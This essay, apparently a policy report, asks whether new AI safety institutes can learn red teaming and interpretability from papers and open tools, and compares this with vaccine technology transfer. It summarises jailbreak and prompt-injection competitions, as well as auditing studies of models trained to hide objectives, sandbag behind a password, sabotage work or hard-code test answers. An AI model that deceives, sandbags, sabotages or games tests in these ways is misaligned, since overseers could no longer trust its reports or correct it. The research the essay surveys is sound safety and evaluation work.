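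A tester who knows the subject, such as a biologist or a fraud investigator, can catch errors that others would miss. A model asked for a laboratory method may write two pages that look expert but leave out a step without which nothing will grow. Some of this knowledge can go into a marking scheme. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, judge models scored laboratory methods written by other models on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant something essential was missing. The institute then had some of the methods checked in a real laboratory. But someone who knows the biology has to write the marking scheme.

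Other people know how models behave. They have a sense of which refusals are firm and when a model is making things up. They probably learn most of this by using models a lot, and some of it goes out of date with each new release.

Testers also need to know the language and society in which the harm would occur. A reader in London might see nothing dangerous in a false rumour about a poisoned well that could start a fight between two villages. In the Network's joint tests, people's verdicts differed most from those of judge models in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and three public events, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask who gets to define bad behaviour by a model. Skill at attacking models gives a tester no special right to decide that for another country.

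### What a guide can teach

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) sets out 15 steps, from deciding to launch a red team to following up after repairs. It is for companies that build or provide AI systems, but a government institute could use most of it. A beginner would learn to keep the attackers independent of the system's developers, decide in advance what counts as a successful attack, repeat attacks because a model's answers vary, and keep logs. The guide also describes the main kinds of attack known at the time and warns that new ones appear daily.

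It can do much less for the other two skills. For a medical system, the Japanese institute recommends bringing in doctors, pharmacists, nurses or lawyers who know health law. For a service with many kinds of users, it suggests considering people from a wide range of cultures. This is sensible advice about whom to look for, but it doesn't teach what those people know. Even for the attacks, the institute says the person in charge needs "a high level of expertise", and that an organisation without such a person should consider hiring outsiders.

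The Japanese institute tried out red teaming on a system that looks up documents before answering, then added more detailed instructions to its guide, along with Japanese-language examples of the documents a team should produce.

For ordinary computer security, the Japan AI Safety Institute refers readers to NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*. The guide divides a test break-in into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Anyone has been able to read these steps for 18 years, but companies still pay specialists to break into their networks. They may partly be paying for an independent opinion, but a good public description of the work clearly hasn't made the skill common.

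### How unevenly testers succeed

The best figures come from public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents through material the agents had to read, such as emails and files. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The top 50 people accounted for roughly 88% of the successes, or about 150 each, while the rest averaged two or three.

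The 50 most active players made roughly 88% of the attempts. If they were also the 50 with the most successes, they succeeded about 3.2% of the time, the same rate as everyone else. They would have had more successes because they averaged about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for the others. Persistence therefore explains the figures at least as well as skill does. Skill may still have mattered, since the best players could have chosen harder targets, and people who kept succeeding had more reason to continue.

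Skill shows more clearly in the kinds of attack people found. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. Four of the five groups they found each came from a single person. This is not very surprising, because nearly identical texts are likely to have the same author. The breadth of some attacks is more impressive. One person's attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine of the models.

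Differences between testers also grow as the tasks get harder. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 11 tasks. Of the 217 players who solved at least one task, 98% solved the introductory task and 34% solved the last one. Among the 124 who solved at least ten tasks, 73 solved the last. Of the 46 players with fewer solutions who tried it, only one succeeded. The last task counts towards the ten, which slightly raises the stronger group's success rate. Another 287 people signed up and solved nothing, though many may never have tried.

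Neither contest measured whether training helps. The weaker players might have caught up after a month of working with a good teacher or studying the stronger players' logs alone.

### How long do experts need?

The British institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests. Its trends report compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours to get past the second's. The first attack used a weakness that was already public, but the second required them to invent a new one. The institute expects a novice would have taken far longer. It had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

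Progress on safeguards has been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the institute's safeguards testing, describes a model whose safeguards took about five hours to defeat on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. In 2026 the institute's staff needed six hours to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem stopped the institute from checking the final version.

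A tester's skill matters more as safeguards improve. Anyone who can search the web may be able to defeat a poorly defended model, but defeating the best-defended ones requires inventing new attacks. The hours a test takes depend on the testers as well as the model. If the British team became faster between its two tests, the 40-fold increase in hours understates how much the safeguards improved. If a new institute spent 30 hours on a similar model, it couldn't tell how much of the difference from the British result came from stronger safeguards and how much from its own inexperience. It couldn't calibrate itself against that result either, because the trends report doesn't name the two models.

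Software can replace some of this skill. The research nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known elements of attacks, some of which its staff had found on public forums. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak with this toolkit. It was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost over $14,000. But for some models, human expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced its own automated method, which works against the best-defended systems. Experts had to invent that method, but running it may take much less skill.

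### What "no weakness found" means

Red teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. The tester's skill therefore matters far more when a test finds no weakness than when it finds one.

If a tester finds a weakness, other people can run the same attack on the same model and check the result, whatever the tester's background. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The British and American institutes coordinated the judging, with AI systems giving the first verdict and human experts available for appeals. The organisers later reran 4,700 of the attacks, without the people who had invented them, on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. Most models broke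 their rules in nearly all the situations within 10 to 100 tries.

Checking a reported attack isn't always quick, because the same attack may work on one try and fail on the next. A single failed rerun therefore proves little. If an attack works half the time, three tries give about an 88% chance of at least one success, compared with 50% for one try. The developer may also have fixed the weakness in the meantime. Anyone can see that a model answered, but it may take a biologist to judge whether the answer was accurate enough to be dangerous.

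A failure to find a weakness is much harder to interpret. Suppose a model has a serious weakness that an expert would find in seven hours on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. If T is a tester's average time, the chance of finding nothing in t hours is

e^(−t/T)

After 40 hours, the expert would have a 0.3% chance of having missed the weakness, compared with 56% for a tester who is ten times slower. Both could truthfully write "no weakness found in 40 hours of testing", but only the expert's report would be reassuring. Extra time would help the slower tester, unless the attack depended on an idea that would never occur to them. This is a practical case of the experimenter's regress, because the reader can't judge the result without first judging the tester.

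Red-teaming results also depend on what the tester was looking for. Franco (2026), who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran automated attacks on Claude Fable 5 and concluded that it was still "reliably breakable". A month later, FAR.AI reported that it had found no universal jailbreak for the same model. Both results can be right because the two testers counted different things. Franco tried 7,826 different harmful requests across ten categories and counted individual successes that a panel of three judge models confirmed. FAR.AI counted an attack only if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking.

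An institute that finds no successful attacks should therefore report who did the testing, how long they spent and what they would have counted as a success. It should also report how the same people did on models with known weaknesses, which could include a reference model. CSET suggests also testing a version of the model without safeguards. If that version can't give a harmful answer either, the safeguards may not be why the attacks failed.

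### Local knowledge and rare specialists

A new institute has the clearest advantage in testing for harms that depend on local knowledge. Someone who has worked in a country's benefits office knows better than anyone a foreign institute could send which false documents would be accepted. Davies's figures suggest that these harms are also a good place to start. If safeguards outside biology often fail within minutes, a tester with modest skill at attacking models could find real weaknesses in this area, provided they can recognise them.

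Red teaming benefits from large and varied groups of testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a pilot exercise for NIST that enrolled 457 people, and a Singaporean one that looked for bias in nine countries and languages. Most participants in such exercises don't need to be expert attackers, especially if the institute pairs them with one. But being in the country doesn't guarantee an institute a varied group. If its staff all come from the capital and work in English, they may know little more about rural scams than a tester in London does.

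For the best-defended models, a few rare specialists are likely to be more useful than a large team. Practising on easier models may not prepare people for this work. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their competition and tried them on other models. No attack that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open Chinese model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to beat. Attacks that had beaten Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

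The public data has the same limitation. Dziemian and colleagues released the competition's software and 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen, none of which worked on any closed model. They gave the full collection to the British and American institutes and offered to run it for others on request. There are good security reasons for withholding the rest, but a new institute that studies only the public attacks will see none that worked on the closed models its government is probably most worried about.

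Competitions could help a new institute find specialists and check the ones it has. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists several more rounds of the hijacking competition during 2026. An institute could enter its own staff, who would attack the same models under the same rules as hundreds of other people. If they did badly, the institute would know to put little weight on their failure to find a weakness elsewhere. A good result would be reassuring about their skill at attacking agents, but would be little evidence that they could judge whether an answer in biology is dangerous.

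## Can interpretability be learned from papers and open tools?

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internals for things, such as a concealed objective, that red teamers may miss when they judge it by its answers. A new institute can download most of the tools, but papers are less helpful for deciding where in the model to look and whether to trust the findings.

### Splitting a model's activity into features

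As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. It would be convenient if each number stood for one idea, but most of them contribute to many unrelated ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites the list, x, as a weighted sum of fixed patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each pattern d is a feature, and its weight f is how strongly that feature is present. There may be more than 100,000 features, but training pushes almost all the weights to zero for any one token. A common way to do this is to minimise the squared error of the sum plus a penalty that grows with the total of the weights. Researchers then name each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. If those passages all discuss laws about AI, researchers might call the feature "AI regulation".

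Running an autoencoder that somebody else has trained is mostly a software job. The company Goodfire has released trained autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and mentors newcomers, advises beginners to learn how to use autoencoders but says they needn't train one (Nanda, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, 2025).

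Choosing where to look takes more judgement, because someone has to pick the layer, the prompts and which of the thousands of features to read. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used Goodfire's autoencoder on one layer, ran 50 general prompts and kept the 50 strongest features for each token. The output was still too long and noisy for their AI agent to use until they had filtered it in several stages.

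Telling whether the features are real is harder still. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data made from features they had chosen. Three of the designs found only 7–9% of those features, although the features they learned, added together, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real models, the researchers compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they had constrained some parts to random values. The trained ones scored 0.90 for how easy their features were to interpret, and the partly random ones 0.87. The partly random ones did very slightly better on a test of editing the model's behaviour. An institute that relied on these scores could hardly tell a good autoencoder from a poor one.

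### Would two institutes find the same features?

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, which affect the features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data and changed only the random seed. In one with about 131,000 features, only 30% also appeared under other seeds. Two institutes that each trained their own autoencoder could therefore end up with mostly different lists of features, even if neither made a mistake. If both downloaded Goodfire's, their lists would match, but only because they had used the same file.

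The disagreement may matter less than it seems. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the useful information, while most of the others respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Groups of unstable features also tended to span the same subspace from one seed to the next, much as two surveyors can describe the same field with different measurements, one using distances north and east and the other distances north-east and south-east. An institute could check a finding by training several autoencoders and trusting mainly the features that recur. That rule is easy to write down, though following it takes more computing power.

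### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

An autoencoder shows which features are present but not how they lead to an answer. Attribution graphs are meant to show how. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model produced "Austin". They wanted to know whether it had first identified the state as Texas or had only memorised a link between the two cities.

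The researchers first built a stand-in for part of the model out of 30 million features. With the rest of the model held fixed, one feature's direct effect on a later one is its strength multiplied by a fixed weight, so software can calculate all the effects and discard the small ones. The researchers then read the remaining features and grouped related ones by hand into a diagram of a few steps. One path went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another went directly from Dallas to Austin.

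The diagram describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude and switched on California features found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step was real, and much better evidence than the diagram alone.

The software does the calculation, but staff choose the prompt, group the features and design the test. Lindsey and colleagues say that their interface takes some time to master, and that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Collins wanted physicists to publish this sort of figure. If a newcomer is as good as the inventors and the prompts are independent, the newcomer will still fail five times in a row 24% of the time, and ten times in a row about 6%. A newcomer should therefore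 probably keep going after five failures, but it would be sensible to ask for help after ten.

### Did the method travel?

Other groups soon rebuilt the method. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode described several independent versions that reproduced many of the original findings on small open models. Google's Gemma 2, with two billion parameters, also linked Dallas to Austin partly through the intermediate step of Texas and partly by a shortcut. This shows that the method works outside the company that invented it. It is weaker evidence that beginners could do the same, because these groups were already among the most experienced in the field and some of the inventors took part.

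They also wrote down details that a newcomer would otherwise have to discover. Researchers normally shuffle the training data for the stand-in, but storing a billion tokens' worth from every layer of a small Llama model takes over 130 terabytes. They found that skipping the shuffle made training less stable but hardly changed the final result. Collins's laser builders lacked a similar note about their electrodes. They also warn that a common remedy for features that never switch on can keep them active without making them useful, which makes training look more successful than it is.

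Written advice was less helpful when methods disagreed. Earlier research suggested that models add numbers by representing them on a kind of spiral. Attribution graphs of the same task showed something more like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of numbers. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the stand-in model breaks up the spiral. Someone who ran the software correctly but didn't know the earlier work would have had little reason to doubt the lookup table.

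Attribution graphs have become easy to make. By August 2025, people had generated more than 7,000 on the website Neuronpedia, which needs no computing set-up, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers academics software for training the stand-in model as well. Understanding them takes longer. When Anthropic released its tools, it included graphs that it hadn't yet analysed and invited others to analyse them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the grouping of features and gives useful labels, but its method ignores where a feature sits in the model and how influence flows between features, whereas people tracing a graph often start from the answer and work backwards.

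### Finding a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known test of this skill in people, an auditing game. Developers often train a model using a second model, the reward model, which scores its answers. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in such scoring, for instance by recommending films when nobody had asked for any, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do.

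Three of the four succeeded, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. This is encouraging, but the sample is so small that the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The game also had no comparison group of beginners. Anthropic later gave AI agents the same problem, and its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent solved it 13% of the time, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a search of the model's training data were key to winning, and an outside institute may have neither the tools nor access to the data.

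Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt a model with a hidden objective on Llama so that anyone could study it. They tested two techniques that try to get the model to reveal its objective by having it write as someone other than the assistant. These had worked in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but both almost always failed on the copy in 100 tries each. The first result could easily be chance, since a technique with a 1.2% success rate would fail in all 100 tries about 30% of the time. The drop from 11.4% is too large to be easily explained by chance. The copy had gone through a different training process, so a technique that works on one model with a hidden objective may fail on another with the same objective.

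One feature in a public autoencoder was active when the copy of Llama added unwanted film recommendations or needless decimal places, and also on the documents used to train it to do so. But in the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical writing, including chemistry. The researchers knew what they had planted, and they say they are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped a team that did not know.

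### When the experts fail too

Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained five models, two of which would do badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours they had classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would give one or no correct answers 19% of the time, so the first result doesn't prove that the methods were harmful, but it gives no sign that they helped.

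The team had used true-or-false classifiers on the models' internal numbers, which correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models. The classifiers also raised false alarms, because the opposing team had trained models to have harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives. The team tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when it already knew which models were sandbagging.

This was the oldest of the national institutes, and its staff had prepared most of their techniques in advance. A mentor might not have helped them do much better, because it isn't clear that anyone had the skill this problem required.

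An easier game went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who audits Anthropic's real models classified all five correctly within two hours. An AI agent had held about 2,100 conversations with the models and written summaries, but the summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The researcher found the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts. This suggests that experience helps, but the study tested only one expert and no novices, so it can't show how much. The researcher also never looked inside the models, so this wasn't a test of interpretability.

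### Having a clue and using it

AuditBench tested an AI agent as the investigator on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model generate many varied openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. On the models most strongly trained not to confess, tools that examine a model's internals made the agent slightly worse on average.

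Autoencoders did help in some cases. One model was hostile to AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with the best tools that didn't look inside the model. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder produced a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was an excellent clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a good hypothesis is easier than thinking of one.

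The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a human newcomer or a stronger model might have learned more from the same clue. The results also depend heavily on what the researchers planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that an agent recovered planted racial biases in medical models more often than gender biases, and gender biases more often than age biases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with ones that arise naturally. This gives institutes that want to use reference models to check their staff a reason to plant many kinds of behaviour in several ways.

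### Tutorials or mentors?

Nanda's guide supports both sides of the argument. He calls interpretability "an unusually easy field to learn about on your own" because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick feedback. He recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on small projects of one to five days each. In one of the first exercises, the learner takes the average difference between a model's internal numbers on happy and sad prompts, adds it to the model's internal numbers as it writes, and checks that the writing becomes more cheerful. Someone who can program could do this without a researcher's help.

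But Nanda also says that a good mentor greatly speeds up learning, and that he doesn't know how to teach the design of experiments except through experience. He was surprised how much difference a weekly meeting made. In MATS, a mentoring programme, people new to the field often publish a paper at a leading conference within a few months. Nanda chooses his own students there, so some of that success must be due to their talent, and he has an obvious reason to think well of mentoring. He also credits better AI tools with much of his students' recent improvement.

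A mentor can also tell a newcomer which methods to avoid. Nanda thinks that small refinements to sparse autoencoders were a fad that was nearly over by September 2025, although he still recommends autoencoders for exploring puzzling behaviour. Because so many old papers and tools remain online without a warning, a new institute might easily work on autoencoders for its first year. Newcomers can avoid that mistake by reading Nanda's published opinion, but they will need someone to update it.

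Open tools seem to have removed most of the barrier to running these methods, but they haven't done the same for choosing a question or doubting an attractive answer. Few outsiders have put the tools to a public test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the part of a competition about finding where a model stores particular variables, though that team improved substantially on earlier methods. For a government, the most useful detail in Nanda's account is the weekly meeting, because it suggests that a new team may need an hour of an expert's time each week rather than a permanent expert of its own.

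### What an institute can do now

The Model Transparency Team at Britain's AI Security Institute has made detecting sandbagging a main focus. The institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* calls methods that look inside a model promising but fragile, and notes that they need deeper access than outside testers often get. The most reliable remedy in its game was training each model on a single correct answer from the test, which restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. This training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

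The models from the institute's game and from AuditBench are public, so a newcomer can practise on problems with known answers. This is much harder to arrange for most red teaming. One member of staff could mix several of these models with a few ordinary ones, remove the labels and give colleagues a week to report what they find. AuditBench covers 14 behaviours, so staff could learn on seven and be tested on the other seven.

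## What happened when vaccine technology was transferred?

Governments and companies have transferred vaccine production between countries for decades. In this kind of technology transfer, one organisation gives another a working process and the know-how to run it. The results are easier to count than in AI testing, because a manufacturer either ends up with an approved vaccine or doesn't.

Besides the recipe, the new manufacturer needs suitable buildings and equipment, and staff who can run them. Its laboratory has to test every batch, because biological production is unpredictable and one good batch doesn't guarantee another. The country's regulator must approve the vaccine, and then somebody, often a government, has to buy it.

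Transferring even the simplest stage of vaccine production, putting the vaccine into vials, can take a lot of people. *From lab to mass production* (Panagopoulos and Sideri, 2023) describes how Pfizer taught another large company, Thermo Fisher, to do this for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The companies exchanged more than 500 confidential files and at least 5,000 pages of documents. Pfizer also assigned 24 people to the transfer, which took seven months instead of the typical 18 or so. Pfizer evidently didn't think the documents alone would be enough, and few AI institutes will ever receive 5,000 pages of instructions.

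### How often does a transfer succeed?

Chadwick, Sparrow and colleagues (2026), in *Influenza Vaccine Technology Transfer*, cite an earlier count of 92 vaccine transfers between 1988 and 2010, most of them in India, China and Brazil. Researchers studied 73 in depth and found that 29 had led to a nationally licensed vaccine. Nine of these vaccines also gained prequalification from the World Health Organization (WHO), which international buyers such as UNICEF require.

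Transfers can have a success rate of 40% even if each part usually goes right. If a transfer needed five things, and each had an 83% chance of being in place, all five would be in place only about 39% of the time. The requirements for real transfers are a little less strict. One expert told Chadwick and colleagues that strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another, as long as nothing is missing altogether.

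Chadwick and colleagues then looked at influenza vaccines. In 2023 they surveyed 24 people from manufacturers and outside bodies, interviewed many of them, and collected details of 18 transfers. The companies had completed 15 of these, abandoned two and were still working on one. The team also found published records of eight more recipients.

| | Number studied | Gained an approved vaccine |
|---|---|---|
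| Many diseases, 1988–2010 | 73 transfers | 29 (40%) |
| Influenza, survey and interviews | 18 transfers | 13 (72%) |
| Influenza, published records | 8 recipients | 4 (50%) |

The 72% figure is probably too high. Chadwick and colleagues contacted only manufacturers that still existed, so a company that closed after a failed transfer couldn't have taken part. They knew of 30 manufacturers that had been involved in an influenza transfer, and 13 of them answered. Those with a success to report may have been more willing to answer. The older 40% figure may be too low, because some of those transfers may have started too recently to have produced a vaccine.

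Neither figure is strong evidence of how beginners fare, because most of the influenza recipients were established manufacturers. One exception was the Mechnikov Institute in Nicaragua, a new institute set up to make influenza vaccine. It gained national approval and, six years later, WHO prequalification. This shows that a newcomer can succeed, but one case is not enough to estimate how often that happens.

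Announcements of transfers are much easier to find than results. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a health charity, tracked 112 commitments to transfer vaccine technology. According to Chadwick and colleagues, there are no data on their outcomes.

### What went with speed?

The 15 completed influenza transfers took 4.5 years on average. At least half took three years or less, but one took 15 years. The 13 approved vaccines took an average of 5.3 years from the start of the agreement to approval.

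Companies tended to finish a transfer sooner if they had received a technology before, or if they only put a supplier's vaccine into vials rather than learning to make it themselves. Several recipients said that their first transfer had made later ones more efficient, and some suppliers prefer a recipient to start by filling vials for this reason. One company began with labels and packaging, then moved on to filling and formulation, and earned more at each stage.

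These patterns are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Only four of the ten recipients had earlier experience of a transfer, and Chadwick and colleagues compared average times on nine factors, so chance could easily have produced some of the differences. Direct deals between two companies also looked faster than transfers through WHO's influenza programme, but that comparison is unfair to WHO because the programme's members had often taken on harder stages of production.

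In one of the two abandoned transfers, the recipient had little experience and struggled to show that the technology worked. The supplier gave little help and told it to sort things out itself. The recipient attributed this lack of interest to its home market being too small. Its later transfers, in which suppliers sent technical teams to fix problems on the spot, went better. That fits Collins's account of the laser builders, although the company had also gained experience by then.

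### Somebody has to want the vaccine

The survey asked people to rank the five most important conditions for success from a list of 17, with five points for the top choice and one for the fifth. A government's commitment to local production and procurement came first with 61 of the 360 points. Meeting regulatory standards came second (50) and having a viable local market came third (46). Recruiting, training and keeping staff got 24.

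The outside experts also ranked government commitment highly, though unlike the manufacturers they had no products to sell to governments. The list didn't include good documentation or hands-on help from the supplier, so the ranking can't show how much either of those matters. In the interviews, several people stressed the importance of hands-on training at the supplier's site.

A transfer can succeed technically and still disappoint, as it did at the Serum Institute of India. The institute gained approval for several influenza vaccines, and WHO prequalification, but struggled to keep production going because India had little demand for a seasonal influenza vaccine and no policy of giving one. Elsewhere, a foreign supplier halved its price once a local vaccine was on sale, undercutting the local vaccine by 20 cents.

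Interest in influenza vaccines rose after the 2009 pandemic and then faded. Manufacturers have to pay wages between pandemics, so they need something to make in the meantime. One manufacturer said that ideal preparedness would need "a magical mechanism to support me while I wait for the next pandemic". Competitors also recruit highly trained staff, so a country can pay for a transfer and then lose the people who learned from it.

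A transfer can have benefits beyond the intended vaccine, even if that vaccine is never produced. WHO's influenza programme helped Egypt and Iran to build working regulators, although the manufacturers in both countries abandoned their transfers. In eight of the 11 transfers with data, the recipient had applied its new skills or equipment to other influenza vaccines.

### From travelling experts to a hub

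WHO started its influenza programme because it feared a bird flu pandemic and because most of the world's flu vaccine factories were in rich countries. It eventually supported manufacturers in 14 low- and middle-income countries. Most of these manufacturers had no company to supply the know-how, so WHO had to find another source.

At first, WHO sent experts to manufacturers. Martin Friede, who coordinates vaccine research at WHO, recalled in an interview for Herder and Benavides (2024), *‘Our project, your problem?’*, that retired people who had made influenza vaccines were easy to find, but they were mostly elderly and "got very tired going around the world teaching the same process". WHO therefore set up a central hub where manufacturers could send their staff. It was based at the Netherlands Vaccine Institute, a public body with experience of both production and technology transfer.

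A hub saves teachers time because they can teach several companies at once. Suppose an expert needs four weeks to teach one company. Visiting 14 companies in turn would take 56 weeks, plus travel. Teaching staff from four or five companies together at a hub would take three courses, or 12 weeks.

But a hub can't fix a machine in another country, and WHO kept sending consultants to manufacturers. Experts who had worked on the programme told Chadwick and colleagues that these visits were one of its main strengths. The hub could teach everyone the general process once, and the consultants could then deal with whatever was different about a particular factory.

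By 2023 the programme's members were producing 14% of the world's seasonal influenza vaccine. Some of them might have produced as much without WHO's help, and a few large manufacturers probably account for much of the total. One expert thought the programme should have given more help to fewer companies, and should have decided in advance when to stop funding those that made no progress. A recipient complained that the programme had concentrated on skills and buildings and given too little thought to who would buy the vaccine.

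AI testing is so new that it has no equivalent of the retired influenza experts. Nearly everyone who is good at it already has a full-time job doing it, which leaves even less time for teaching.

### Does giving the recipe away help?

*Contrasting academic approaches to COVID-19 vaccine production and distribution* (Contreras and Shadlen, 2024) compares the very different ways two university teams shared their vaccines. A Texas team from Baylor College of Medicine and Texas Children's Hospital didn't patent its vaccine and won wide praise for an "open source" approach. Oxford University licensed its vaccine exclusively to the drug company AstraZeneca, and critics accused the university of abandoning its public mission.

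AstraZeneca's engineers then taught manufacturers around the world. In all, 25 manufacturers in 15 countries learned to make the Oxford vaccine or put it into vials. By June 2023 they had produced about 3.1 billion doses, compared with about 100 million of the Texas vaccine. The Serum Institute of India made around 60% of the Oxford doses, but the other 40% was still about 12 times the Texas total.

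Both the Texas team and AstraZeneca relied on people to pass on what they knew, so this was not a comparison of written instructions with personal teaching. AstraZeneca had far more people to send. The Texas team never published its manufacturing know-how for anyone to use, as open-source programmers do with their code. It gave data and continuing help to selected manufacturers, and formed partnerships with one in India and one in Indonesia.

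Timing also explains much of the difference. The Texas vaccine gained its first approval about a year after Oxford's, when the world already had more COVID-19 vaccine than it could use. Contreras and Shadlen argue that the delay was partly because the Texas team lacked a large partner and outside funding. They add that the Texas vaccine should have been easier to transfer, because many manufacturers in poorer countries already used similar methods. The comparison is reasonable evidence that free access to an invention doesn't spread it far by itself, but it doesn't show how many doses the Texas team could have achieved with AstraZeneca's staff and money.

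### Making a vaccine without its inventor

WHO's programme for mRNA vaccines comes closer to testing what people can do with published information. An mRNA vaccine gives cells temporary instructions for making a viral protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. During the pandemic, Pfizer and Moderna sold most of their doses to rich countries. In June 2021, WHO chose Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach manufacturers in other low- and middle-income countries to make it. WHO runs the programme with the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed organisation that negotiates licences for medicines.

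The original budget assumed that an established mRNA company would share its technology, but according to Herder and Benavides, none was interested. Afrigen's chief executive, Petro Terblanche, recalled that the companies "didn't even want to talk".

Afrigen made its own vaccine candidate within six months. Its scientists copied the composition of Moderna's vaccine from public information. Stanford University researchers had published the sequence of the mRNA, according to Panagopoulos and Sideri, and Moderna had promised not to enforce its patents during the pandemic. A laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg used public information to design the circular DNA used as the template for the mRNA.

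The mRNA also has to go inside tiny droplets of fat, which many people expected to be the hardest part. Afrigen bought a machine for this from a Canadian company, which also sells a ready-made mixture of fats. Afrigen's scientific director, Caryn Fenner, said the machine wasn't that difficult to use and wondered "what was all the hype about". The Canadian engineers had designed it so that users needed much less skill.

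This is a success for published information, and the established companies' refusal makes it more impressive. But the people who used the information were professional vaccine scientists and university researchers, who could fill in what it left out. Herder and Benavides describe the outside help they received as limited, whereas Panagopoulos and Sideri give much of the credit to expert advice from WHO, the Medicines Patent Pool and scientists around the world.

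The programme sent Afrigen's candidate vaccine to a laboratory in Marseille that had already tested COVID-19 vaccines in hamsters. Marie-Paule Kieny, who chairs the board of the Medicines Patent Pool, explained that people would believe the French laboratory if it found the vaccine as good as Moderna's, but wouldn't take Afrigen's word for it. The plan was then for the French scientists to teach the hamster test to a university in Cape Town. A new AI institute might likewise ask an experienced one to repeat its first important tests.

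### From a laboratory to a factory

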